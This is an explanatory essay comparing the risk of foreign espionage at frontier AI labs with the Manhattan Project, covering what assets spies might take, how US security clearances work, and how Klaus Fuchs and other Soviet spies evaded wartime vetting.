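# Foreign Espionage at Frontier AI Labs and in the Manhattan Project

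## What spies could take from an AI lab, and what clearances are meant to prevent

Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are commercial firms that build the most capable AI models. Most of their staff hold no security clearance, which is a government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, cleared its staff, split up their work and watched them, but Soviet spies still took the bomb's design. This history alone cannot show whether today's labs face a comparable or greater risk from foreign spies, because the labs hold different kinds of secrets and a thief would use them differently.

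The labs have begun to guard against espionage. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that they were recruiting from US intelligence agencies. Revelio Labs, a recruitment-data company, counted 33 recruitments for insider-threat work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine (Huxiu, *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, 2026). An insider is someone with legitimate access who takes or passes on secrets. A foreign service may have planted, recruited or coerced the insider, or the insider may have acted alone. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources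 say* (2026).

### The Manhattan Project in brief

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Army ran the project until the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. University laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley did much of the supporting research. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, including construction workers and administrators as well as researchers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

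Britain and Canada were partners in the Manhattan Project. British physicists came to the United States in 1943, some to Los Alamos, and Canada hosted work on a heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally against Germany, but the project's security officers tried to keep the bomb secret from it as well as from Germany and Japan. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Department of Energy, records that they succeeded against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union, whose intelligence services could draw on ideological sympathy among Americans, Britons and émigrés.

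The basic idea of the bomb was never secret. News of fission had spread around the world before the Manhattan Project began, and a well-read physicist could see that an explosive chain reaction might be possible. The project had to hide the existence of a large effort and the engineering that made a bomb work. Similarly, researchers published the general recipe for large language models years ago, and AI labs now guard the details that make one model better than another.

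### What there is to steal

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights, training data, private code, new algorithmic techniques and research with national security implications as what lab staff in sensitive roles handle. Spies could also take a company's plans.

| Asset | What it consists of | Likely ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that make up a model; whoever copies them can run it | Copying by an insider, hacking |
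| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods for building or training better models | Memory, conversation, overhearing, hiring staff away, hacking of notes |
| Training data | The collected text, code and other material, and the filters that clean it | Copying, hacking |
| Code | The software that trains, tests and runs models | Copying, hacking |
| Plans | Budgets, chip purchases, release dates, dealings with governments | Overhearing, hidden recorders, searches of internal documents |
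| Unreleased findings | Test results and discoveries that the lab has not published | Memory, copying, use of an unreleased model |

A model's weights are the most complete thing a spy could steal. The file can be terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers notes that copying it would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and warns that a thief could run the stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. However, the thief would need enough chips to run the model, and the copy would not improve when the original did. The lab can also restrict access to the weights. Sella Nevo, lead author of a study of weight security by the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs would not require direct read access to the full weights.

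Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect, because they are often short enough to remember or say aloud. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared them in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness with the methods of quantitative trading firms, where an hour's conversation could tell a competitor enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough, while thousands across the labs had access to the most important secrets. Secrets could leak, he wrote, through such routes as talk at parties, a look through an office window or a very large job offer from a Chinese lab. Trading firms mostly keep their secrets, and he took this as a sign that AI labs could too. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the security of algorithmic secrets a significantly underdeveloped field.

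Hiring is an unusual way to acquire a lab's knowledge because it need not involve stealing any document. A researcher who changes employer brings tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot easily write down. A rival with stolen code may still need someone who knows why it was written that way.

Code and research notes are too long to memorize, as a spy might memorize an idea, but they are harder to restrict than model weights because many employees need them every day. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story AsiaOne carried, that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense enough to deter some thieves in the past, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work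 is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not hold the model weights.

Unreleased findings pose a problem that the Manhattan Project did not have. When a lab tests whether a new model can help make chemical or biological weapons, the test may give whoever runs it dangerous information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that logging who opened which file is not enough in such a case, because the model generates the information on demand. The lab also has to log what people ask the model and what it answers.

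Rivals can get some of this value without spying. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a competitor can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### How a US clearance works

The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes a clearance as a determination that someone is eligible for access to classified information. The three levels correspond to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019. Roughly 1.3 million of them were contractors or others not directly employed by the government, so people who work for private companies can hold clearances.

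*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit, Annex I*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides the vetting process into as many as six steps. For an employee of a private company, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A government agency sponsors the applicant. Nobody can apply alone. The company first decides that the employee needs classified information for government work, and the agency then decides whether to start the process.
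2. The company's security officer opens a questionnaire for the applicant on an online portal run by the DCSA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The form covers such matters as foreign contacts, finances, drug use and arrests. Applicants for a clearance may also have to give fingerprints.
3. The agency checks credit, identity, citizenship and law-enforcement databases. It may grant an interim clearance at this point.
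4. An investigator verifies the answers, collects records and, where the level requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know the applicant. The DCSA carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations.
5. An adjudicator, who must be a government employee, weighs the file against 13 published guidelines. They include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information.
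6. Continuous vetting begins. Automated checks look for signs of trouble in seven categories, among them foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and crime. Clearance holders must also report changes in their own lives and worrying behavior in others.

Few facts disqualify an applicant automatically. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that adjudicators look at the whole person and that there is no blacklist of countries. Most agencies do not use polygraphs, though some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do for certain jobs. An applicant who receives a clearance still needs a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" to see a particular document. The need-to-know rule is a form of compartmentalization, the practice of dividing work so that each person learns only what their own task requires.

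Clearance applicants must generally be US citizens, including naturalized and dual citizens. An agency can give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access in compelling circumstances, but only if investigators can examine the person's previous ten years. The citizenship rule could exclude a large share of researchers at an AI lab. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The rule would exclude a smaller share than that, because some of these researchers have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad.

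The process is also slow. In mid-2026 the trade publication ClearanceJobs reported that an initial Top Secret clearance for a defense-industry applicant took 243 days from start to finish, and a Secret clearance took 197. The government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives averages of 57 and 44 days for the second quarter of fiscal 2026, but these cover only the investigation and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. They leave out adjudication, which was the longest stage for the industry applicants.

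### Why most lab staff have no clearance

Clearance rules protect classified information, while a lab's weights and methods are mostly private company property. They may be worth billions of dollars and matter to national security, but an employee can work on them without a clearance unless the government classifies them. DCSA, the agency that runs most clearance investigations, says in its *FAQs* that the process starts only when an employee will need classified access, so a lab that wanted to clear its whole research staff could not simply sign them up.

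The lab employees who need clearances are mainly those who work with the government on classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared engineers will help the government use its models and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be involved. Some security staff hold clearances too. According to Huxiu, OpenAI asked applicants for a senior investigator job to have one. A researcher who knows how to train a model's successor may not need a clearance, even though an engineer who installs the finished model on a military network does.

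For everyone else, the lab relies on its own vetting. Vetting means any check of a person's identity, history, finances and contacts, whether by a government or a company. Gekker and colleagues say that a standard commercial check typically covers only criminal records and past employment. A clearance investigation examines debts, foreign contacts and travel, substance use and more, and a false answer can bring legal penalties as well as the loss of a job. Several of them work for a company that sells security services to AI labs, so they have an interest in stronger measures, but their description of how the two checks differ matches the government's account of its own process.

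Employment law makes it harder for a company to investigate candidates more deeply. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the report's nature and scope, get written authorization and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment, which is meant to help find and stop foreign spies. Export law does apply to staff without clearances. Just Security explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But that law deals with nationality and licenses, and it does not require companies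 to investigate every employee's loyalty.

Clearances also address only some of the ways secrets leave, and do nothing to stop a hacker in another country. They are meant to keep out people whose loyalties, debts or relationships might lead them to spy, and to catch warning signs later in those who have been cleared. They may stop a volunteer spy, an insider who approaches a foreign service without being recruited, but only if the investigation turns something up or fear of punishment deters the person.

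### Three questions that need different evidence

Arguments about espionage at AI labs often conflate three questions: whether a spy could get in, whether one has, and how much a theft would matter. A lab might be easy to penetrate and still have lost nothing, or it might have lost something that was little use to the thief.

Security reviews and insider testimony can help show whether a spy could get in. In December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported assessments that put both companies below the third of RAND's five security levels, which rate how capable an attacker a lab can keep from stealing its weights. A low rating means that a lab is vulnerable, but it is not evidence that anyone has exploited the vulnerability.

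Evidence of spying at AI labs comes from court records, company disclosures and, eventually, intelligence archives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that many similar cases likely remain unknown. Both findings can be true because research secrets can be stolen without the weights. Both cover only thefts that have come to light, and espionage can stay hidden for decades. The second physicist-spy at Los Alamos became publicly known only in the mid-1990s, when the US government released the results of Venona, its program to decrypt wartime Soviet intelligence cables. Court cases also may not involve a foreign state, since some people steal secrets for a start-up or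 a better job.

How much a theft matters depends on what the recipient could do with the material and how soon it would have had the same thing anyway. Historians can estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project by comparing Soviet records with the date of the first Soviet test. No comparable archive exists for AI, so the best available evidence is indirect, such as how far rival labs lag behind and how much they already get from published research, open-weight models, distillation and hiring.

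The record of existing clearance systems is the main evidence on whether clearances would reduce the risk. It includes cases of cleared people who spied anyway. It is much less informative about the people the process turned away or deterred, because nobody knows how many of them would have become spies.

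## How the Manhattan Project screened and confined its people

The Army ran background checks on Manhattan Project workers and limited what each of them could learn. At Los Alamos, it also read the staff's mail and controlled their travel. But it hired scientists whose files would normally have kept them out, because it wanted the bomb as soon as possible.

### Who checked the staff

Screening began before the Army took charge. From June 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a government body, oversaw uranium research, and its rules required clearances for all employees and strict compartmentalization. The Army built on those rules, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center. In 1942 the new Manhattan District set up a small section to protect staff, plants and documents, while Major John Lansdale ran a semi-secret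 counterintelligence group for the project from the Pentagon. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, wanted tighter control, and by early 1944 he had moved the counterintelligence work into the District. Its security division had eleven branch offices, from New York to Pasadena.

According to the Nuclear Museum, FBI background checks often took several weeks, and investigators contacted relatives and employers. An employee's job usually determined their clearance level. Construction workers had low clearance and learned only what their task required, while leading physicists had the highest and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Army agents rechecked people whose routine check had turned up a warning sign or too little information. These were typically scientists or technicians who had recently come from abroad, especially from Axis-controlled areas.

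The US nuclear program introduced its lettered clearances, including the Q clearance, after the war. The Oak Ridge uranium plant Y-12 (2014) credits them to Thomas O. Jones, a wartime security officer at Los Alamos whom the Atomic Energy Commission hired to run its personnel security. He took the letters P, S and Q from "Personnel Security Questionnaire". Only Q required a full FBI background check.

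The number of people the wartime system processed is uncertain. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report that shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the war ended. These figures count hires rather than clearances, and may include some people twice. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 percent a month, so new workers constantly needed checking. Wellerstein adds that Hanford and Oak Ridge rejected a huge number of applicants, but he gives no figure.

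The FBI was also checking people for the rest of the military. In 1942 it received 110,000 name-check requests a month, which suggests that many workers got a quick search of existing files rather than a full investigation. The District had little room to be selective because it was recruiting nationwide during a critical manpower shortage, according to *General Personnel*, a volume of the Manhattan District's internal history.

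### Cleared because the project needed them

Groves later wrote that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled. Trained scientists were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute.

This practice predated Groves's command. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main physicists working on fission, because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, who headed the office then in charge of the uranium work, overruled the Navy. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush reasoned that because the press was already speculating about fission, a scientist who seemed a risk might do less harm inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than outside it. He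 even thought that if a bomb came within reach, the government should take in practically every American physicist who knew the subject. Bush saw a job on the project as a way to control risky people, whom a modern clearance is meant to keep out.

The best-documented exception is J. Robert Oppenheimer. He held only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943. In the 1930s he had been close to several Communist-front organizations and had given money to causes the Communist Party supported. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's history, he never joined the party.

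That spring Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer on the West Coast, began investigating suspected Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. Several of the suspects were known or thought to be associates of Oppenheimer, and on June 29 Pash concluded that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. He suggested that Groves could replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy who might take over, or call Oppenheimer to Washington and warn him about the Espionage Act. Pash recommended the warning because he thought Oppenheimer wanted the honor that success would bring and would cooperate with any plan that left him in charge. He also proposed giving Oppenheimer two bodyguards who would secretly be counterintelligence agents monitoring him.

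Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance on July 15, after a quick visit to Los Alamos. A few days later he told his staff to issue it without delay, whatever information they had about Oppenheimer, because he was "absolutely essential to the project." In 1947 Groves admitted to the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer, though Groves himself had judged him a fundamentally loyal American.

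Clarence Hiskey, a chemist and Soviet spy, also got a job in a project laboratory at Columbia University, even though his former professors described him to Army investigators as "an out-and-out Red" (Klehr and Haynes, 2023, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*). Communist ties were a warning sign, but they were too common among physicists to identify the spies. According to OSTI, many physicists had been party members before the war, and only some members were willing to supply secrets.

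### Compartmentalization, and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves relied on compartmentalization more than on any other measure. District rules put employees into small teams that could not discuss or inspect other teams' work. The Army also divided up plant blueprints so that no one could learn much about the whole project from them, and it had plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at the electromagnetic uranium plant in Oak Ridge received a plausible but false account of what they were making.

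Laboratories needed written agreements to exchange results. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information Los Alamos could exchange with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which Compton directed. They named the people who could take part and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. The most sensitive information they did allow could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

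Many scientists thought compartmentalization slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed by 18 months the discovery that enough uranium-235 for bombs could be produced. Edward Condon, another physicist, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful back at Westinghouse. But Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. Nobody measured the effect, and all three men had strong opinions about it. James Franck, a physicist who had disliked the policy, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be strict, but he still thought the policy had wasted talent and precious time.

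Los Alamos had looser rules. Groves originally wanted to put its scientists in uniform but backed down when many of the people Oppenheimer was recruiting objected. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world but insisted on free discussion within the laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, his policy by June 1943 was to let staff read any document that would help them work more effectively or protect secrets more easily. The policy placed no limits on conversation, though staff were urged to think before speaking. The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering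 details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

The compromise helped the scientists work together, but it also let any of them learn far more than their own job required. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who were among them, were passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Fences, censors and bodyguards

At Los Alamos, a nine-and-a-half-foot fence with barbed wire and alarms enclosed the technical area. A second fence surrounded the whole community. Everyone needed a pass, and the color of a badge showed which areas its wearer could enter. Censors read all personal mail from December 1943, and the security office reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance telephone calls. Until the fall of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. After that they could make local trips, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and Army security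 men watched the nearby towns.

The scientists were often careless inside the fence. Night patrols collected an average of about thirty documents a week that people had not locked away. Most of the lapses were minor, but Oppenheimer worried that they would give the Army a reason to take over the laboratory's security.

Prominent scientists traveled under false names, Oppenheimer as James Oberhelm and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr as Nicholas Baker. Bodyguards accompanied Oppenheimer, Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi almost continuously. In 1944 Lansdale reported that one of his agents, following Bohr and his son, had kept them from being hit by a car as they wandered through an intersection.

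Other agents worked undercover. One spent more than two years as a hotel clerk, according to a page of the internal history quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

Most leaks did not involve spies. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014) cites the same history's count of more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached people who should not have had it. In 1943, agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who caused a leak usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

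### The silence in the physics journals

Physicists began to keep quiet about fission before the Army was involved. In 1939 refugee scientists in the United States proposed that their colleagues voluntarily withhold papers on uranium fission. American physicists refused at first, but many changed their minds when war broke out. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most scientists to hold back sensitive work.

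Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed a sudden drop in fission papers from Britain and the United States, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him of the danger. The publication ban had kept research results out of Soviet hands, but an attentive reader could infer from it that the Americans and British thought fission worth hiding. Rivals could draw a similar inference if an AI lab suddenly stopped publishing on a subject.

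Moscow had received a warning before Flerov's letter. Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 of British and American talk of a bomb program, probably from John Cairncross, a spy who worked for a British government official. Soviet leaders therefore had another way to learn what the ban revealed, but Flerov had worked it out from a library, without help from a spy.

In 1943 censorship officials asked American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. They advised Groves to let newspapers near Hanford and Oak Ridge print some local news about the sites, because total silence would attract more attention. But in early 1945 seven visiting Indian scientists alarmed the security staff by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. The visitors said they had deduced what the Americans were doing, as any technical person might.

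### The cases that the Army caught

The internal history lists about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Investigators never definitely traced any sabotage to enemy agents. The serious espionage they found was Soviet, mostly at Berkeley and Chicago.

In February 1943 the FBI and Army investigators learned that employees of the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory were giving information to Communist Party members, who passed it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. Months earlier, a party leader had advised one of these employees to stay in his job to learn about the secret work. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army then drafted those it could and gave them nonsensitive posts where it could watch them.

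That August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend on the university's staff had been acting as a go-between for the Soviet Union. He refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to, and then named Haakon Chevalier, who taught Romance languages. The university dismissed Chevalier, although the National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that he passed on any classified information. In 1944 the Radiation Laboratory discharged a scientist who had given Soviet officials information about reactors and newly arrived British scientists.

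The largest known loss was in Chicago, where Hiskey had moved to the Metallurgical Laboratory in October 1943. His contact was Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer living in the United States illegally. Army investigators received a tip in 1944 that Hiskey was a Communist and then saw him meet Adams. They broke into Adams's New York hotel room and found notes suggesting he knew about the project.

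Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him to active duty to get him out of the laboratory. The next day he met Adams and flew to Cleveland, where he arranged for Adams to meet another project chemist, John Chapin. Chapin later swore that he had refused to supply information. The Army sent Hiskey to a base near the Arctic Circle, searched his luggage on the way, and found seven pages of notes outlining the whole project. The Metallurgical Laboratory dismissed other employees whom the FBI suspected of helping Soviet intelligence.

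Nobody stood trial for espionage in the Hiskey case. The Army believed it could prosecute or court-martial Hiskey over the notes, but it feared a trial would expose the project. US officials also did not want to disrupt relations with a wartime ally. After the war, the main obstacle was the evidence, because much of it came from illegal searches and no court would admit it, and Hiskey refused to answer questions. The FBI kept Adams under surveillance but planned to arrest him only if he tried to leave the country, and then on minor immigration and draft charges. He evaded the surveillance in January 1946 and reached Moscow.

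Dismissal and reassignment could remove a suspect quickly and quietly, on less evidence than a conviction would need, but they could also punish people who had done little. The Radiation Laboratory fired Martin Kamen over his contacts with Soviet officers, though Klehr and Haynes say there is no evidence that he took large amounts of information.

### The wartime verdict

The Manhattan Project's internal history states that prompt action by the project's agents in each espionage case had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information." Aftergood dates this assessment to 1944, but it may be somewhat later, because Groves commissioned the history only late that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*.

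The assessment was wrong even about a case that the agents had found. When the Army removed its suspect, Hiskey, it did not know how much Adams had already sent to Moscow. A published Russian collection of documents includes a letter from Adams that arrived there in June 1944, more than two months before the FBI began following him. With the letter he sent about 1,000 pages on film, along with samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of Soviet military intelligence forwarded another 3,869 pages from Adams to a senior official of the Soviet bomb program. Klehr and Haynes caution that some of this material may have come from someone other than Hiskey.

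Officials also had no way to count the spies they had missed. Fuchs, Hall and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, were all at Los Alamos at the same time, and none was caught during the war. Few detected cases could mean that there were few spies or that investigators were missing them, and the same is true at an AI lab that has caught few people.

In early 1944 the project's leaders reported that they had found no espionage by Germany or its allies, though they had seen suspicious signs. That conclusion has held up, but they based it on their agents not having caught anyone, the same kind of evidence that had made them falsely confident about Soviet spying at Los Alamos.

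## The spies the Manhattan Project missed

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during the war: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Others spied at Oak Ridge, in Canada and at a contractor's office in New York. The Army or the British government had given all of them access to secret work.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer* calls Fuchs by far the most damaging spy at the wartime laboratory. His case is also the best for studying how vetting failed, because Britain has released many of the papers in which MI5, its domestic security service, debated whether to trust him.

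### Fuchs's first clearance

Fuchs was born in Germany in 1911. As a student, he belonged to a Social Democratic group at Leipzig and chaired a similar one at Kiel, but he broke with the party in 1932, when it backed Paul von Hindenburg for president, according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*. He joined the Communists. When the Nazis took power in 1933, he fled to Paris and then to Britain, where he studied physics at Bristol and later worked under Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics.

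The British authorities learned of Fuchs's politics almost at once. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable that Fuchs had been a Communist. The German police described him as an election speaker for the party and the leader of a group that tried to break up the Nazis. The British police thought this information was probably biased because it came from the Gestapo, which had good reason to smear a refugee. But Fuchs had in fact been a party member. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) found no sign in MI5's released files that anyone had examined the claim, although Prime Minister Clement Attlee said after Fuchs's trial that officials had looked into it and found no support for it.

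After war broke out, Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy national, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. By 1941 he was back in Edinburgh, and Rudolf Peierls, a German-Jewish refugee working on the British atomic bomb project, Tube Alloys, wanted him in Birmingham. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls's later recollection that there was some difficulty about clearance and that officials told him not to explain the work to Fuchs. Peierls replied that Fuchs would be no use unless he knew exactly what the project was trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house". Compartmentalization was therefore of little help with a theorist like Fuchs, because officials had to either trust him with the whole problem or do without him.

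Fuchs started work in May 1941. According to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on a researcher's blog, his clearance took several more months, which would mean he had the secrets before he was cleared. The post adds that some MI5 staff were later horrified at how carelessly the ministries had acted.

MI5 made a narrow inquiry, asking the Birmingham chief constable whether Fuchs had "come to notice on account of his political activities or associates". The constable replied that Fuchs had not, that Peierls vouched for him, and that Fuchs claimed only a "passive" interest in politics. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5 had concerns but that Fuchs got his clearance anyway. He also became a British citizen.

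Reynolds counts at least four occasions on which someone raised questions about Fuchs. Each time, officials mainly checked whether he was politically active in Britain, and when they found little, they assumed he was safe. But a spy had good reason to stay out of politics, so this check was more likely to catch a campaigner than a spy.

### His offer to the Soviet Union and his transfer to America

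Fuchs had probably not begun to spy when he joined Tube Alloys, so the first check could only have judged whether he might do so later. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his offer to spy to late 1941, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. A Soviet document gives August 1941, and The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942. He approached Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German Communist, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. From 1942 he met Ursula Beurton, a GRU agent, in Banbury and gave her secret documents. He later said he had believed the Soviet Union had a right to know about the bomb.

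MI5 considered Fuchs again in January 1943, when an officer, Daphne Bosanquet, passed on an informant's view that he took part in the usual propaganda but was never prominent in it, and that people thought him a decent fellow. By then he had been in contact with the Soviets for about a year. Later in 1943 she wrote that it was safe to let him continue in his job, since he had been there for some years without apparent trouble. She also thought it unlikely that he was in close touch with anyone of interest. She based this on a two-week check of his mail, but Fuchs delivered his documents in person, so the check was unlikely to catch him.

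Her colleague A. d'Arcy Hughes agreed that Fuchs was unlikely to cause trouble, but wrote that he "might well be expected to be passing information to undesirable quarters". Hughes asked whether such a man should have access to information of the highest secrecy. Hughes's superiors let the clearance stand.

In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to work together on the bomb, and Britain prepared to send a group of scientists to the United States. General Groves insisted that the British clear them first. MI5 had only one day to review Fuchs's case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Spy Who Changed the World*, and officers who wanted to look further were overruled because the project was urgent. Major Garrett of MI5 thought Fuchs would be "rather safer in America", because he would find it hard to contact Communists there.

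The Americans did not run their own check on Fuchs. According to the FBI's file on him, Groves admitted him because the British Supply Mission had assured Groves that British security had cleared every member of the group. The Manhattan District never asked for an investigation of Fuchs or any other member. The FBI could not easily start one itself, since it had agreed in April 1943 to leave people on the bomb project alone unless military intelligence asked for help. It received Fuchs's name only in March 1944, after asking who the British scientists were.

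An American investigation could have found that Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts whose husband had been a member of the Communist Party. MI5 knew about Fuchs's own background but chose not to pass it on. In 1944 Garrett wrote that it did not seem desirable to mention Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities. Groves relied on a British judgment without knowing that some British officers disagreed with it.

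### Los Alamos and Harry Gold

Fuchs first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The GRU transferred him to the Soviet civilian intelligence service, usually called the KGB although its name changed several times. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, describes the arrangements for Fuchs's first meeting with his contact in February 1944. Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and the contact, an American chemist named Harry Gold, would wear gloves and hold a third. The KGB complained internally that it could not think of a worse way to avoid notice, but the meeting went ahead.

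Fuchs lost touch with the KGB when he moved to Los Alamos that summer. He did not know whom to contact, and the KGB did not know where he was. They made contact again when he visited his sister, and Gold then traveled to New Mexico several times to collect Fuchs's reports.

At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division under Hans Bethe. He wrote several reports alone and others with Bethe. His colleagues liked him, and he often lent his car to the physicist Richard Feynman, who used it to visit his wife in hospital. The local security measures were unlikely to expose a man whose job gave him access to the secrets and whose colleagues trusted him.

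### The checks at Harwell

Fuchs returned to Britain in the summer of 1946 and joined the atomic research establishment at Harwell, where he became head of theoretical physics. That year another MI5 officer, Michael Serpell, repeated Hughes's objection, writing that Fuchs's quiet political behavior did not reduce the danger. Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, also reported his doubts about Fuchs to MI5.

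This time MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance, for several months from January 1947. This was a much better test than asking the police about his politics, but it found nothing because, as Kassimeris and Price explain, he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. He later resumed the meetings.

In November 1947 Fuchs visited the United States again. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Army, cleared him by letter within about two weeks of a British request. The FBI, which by then was legally responsible for checking people with access to atomic secrets, had no record that anyone had submitted his name. The commission's general manager confirmed in February 1950 that its policy was still to accept British and Canadian clearances.

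### Venona and the confession

Venona, the US program that decrypted Soviet cables, finally exposed Fuchs. It succeeded partly because Soviet operators had been careless about security. Some cables concerned a source codenamed REST, and later CHARLES, who had passed on documents while working with the British group in America. MI5 narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls.

The FBI identified REST from a report he had given to Soviet intelligence in June 1944. It received a copy from the Atomic Energy Commission on August 29, 1949, the day of the first Soviet nuclear test. The report's author was K. Fuchs. The FBI then sent the British supporting details. Fuchs's name was on a list of Communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document, and in the notebook of Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician whom police had arrested in a spy inquiry in 1946, though no court convicted him.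 These items would have justified another look at Fuchs, but nobody had connected them to his clearance.

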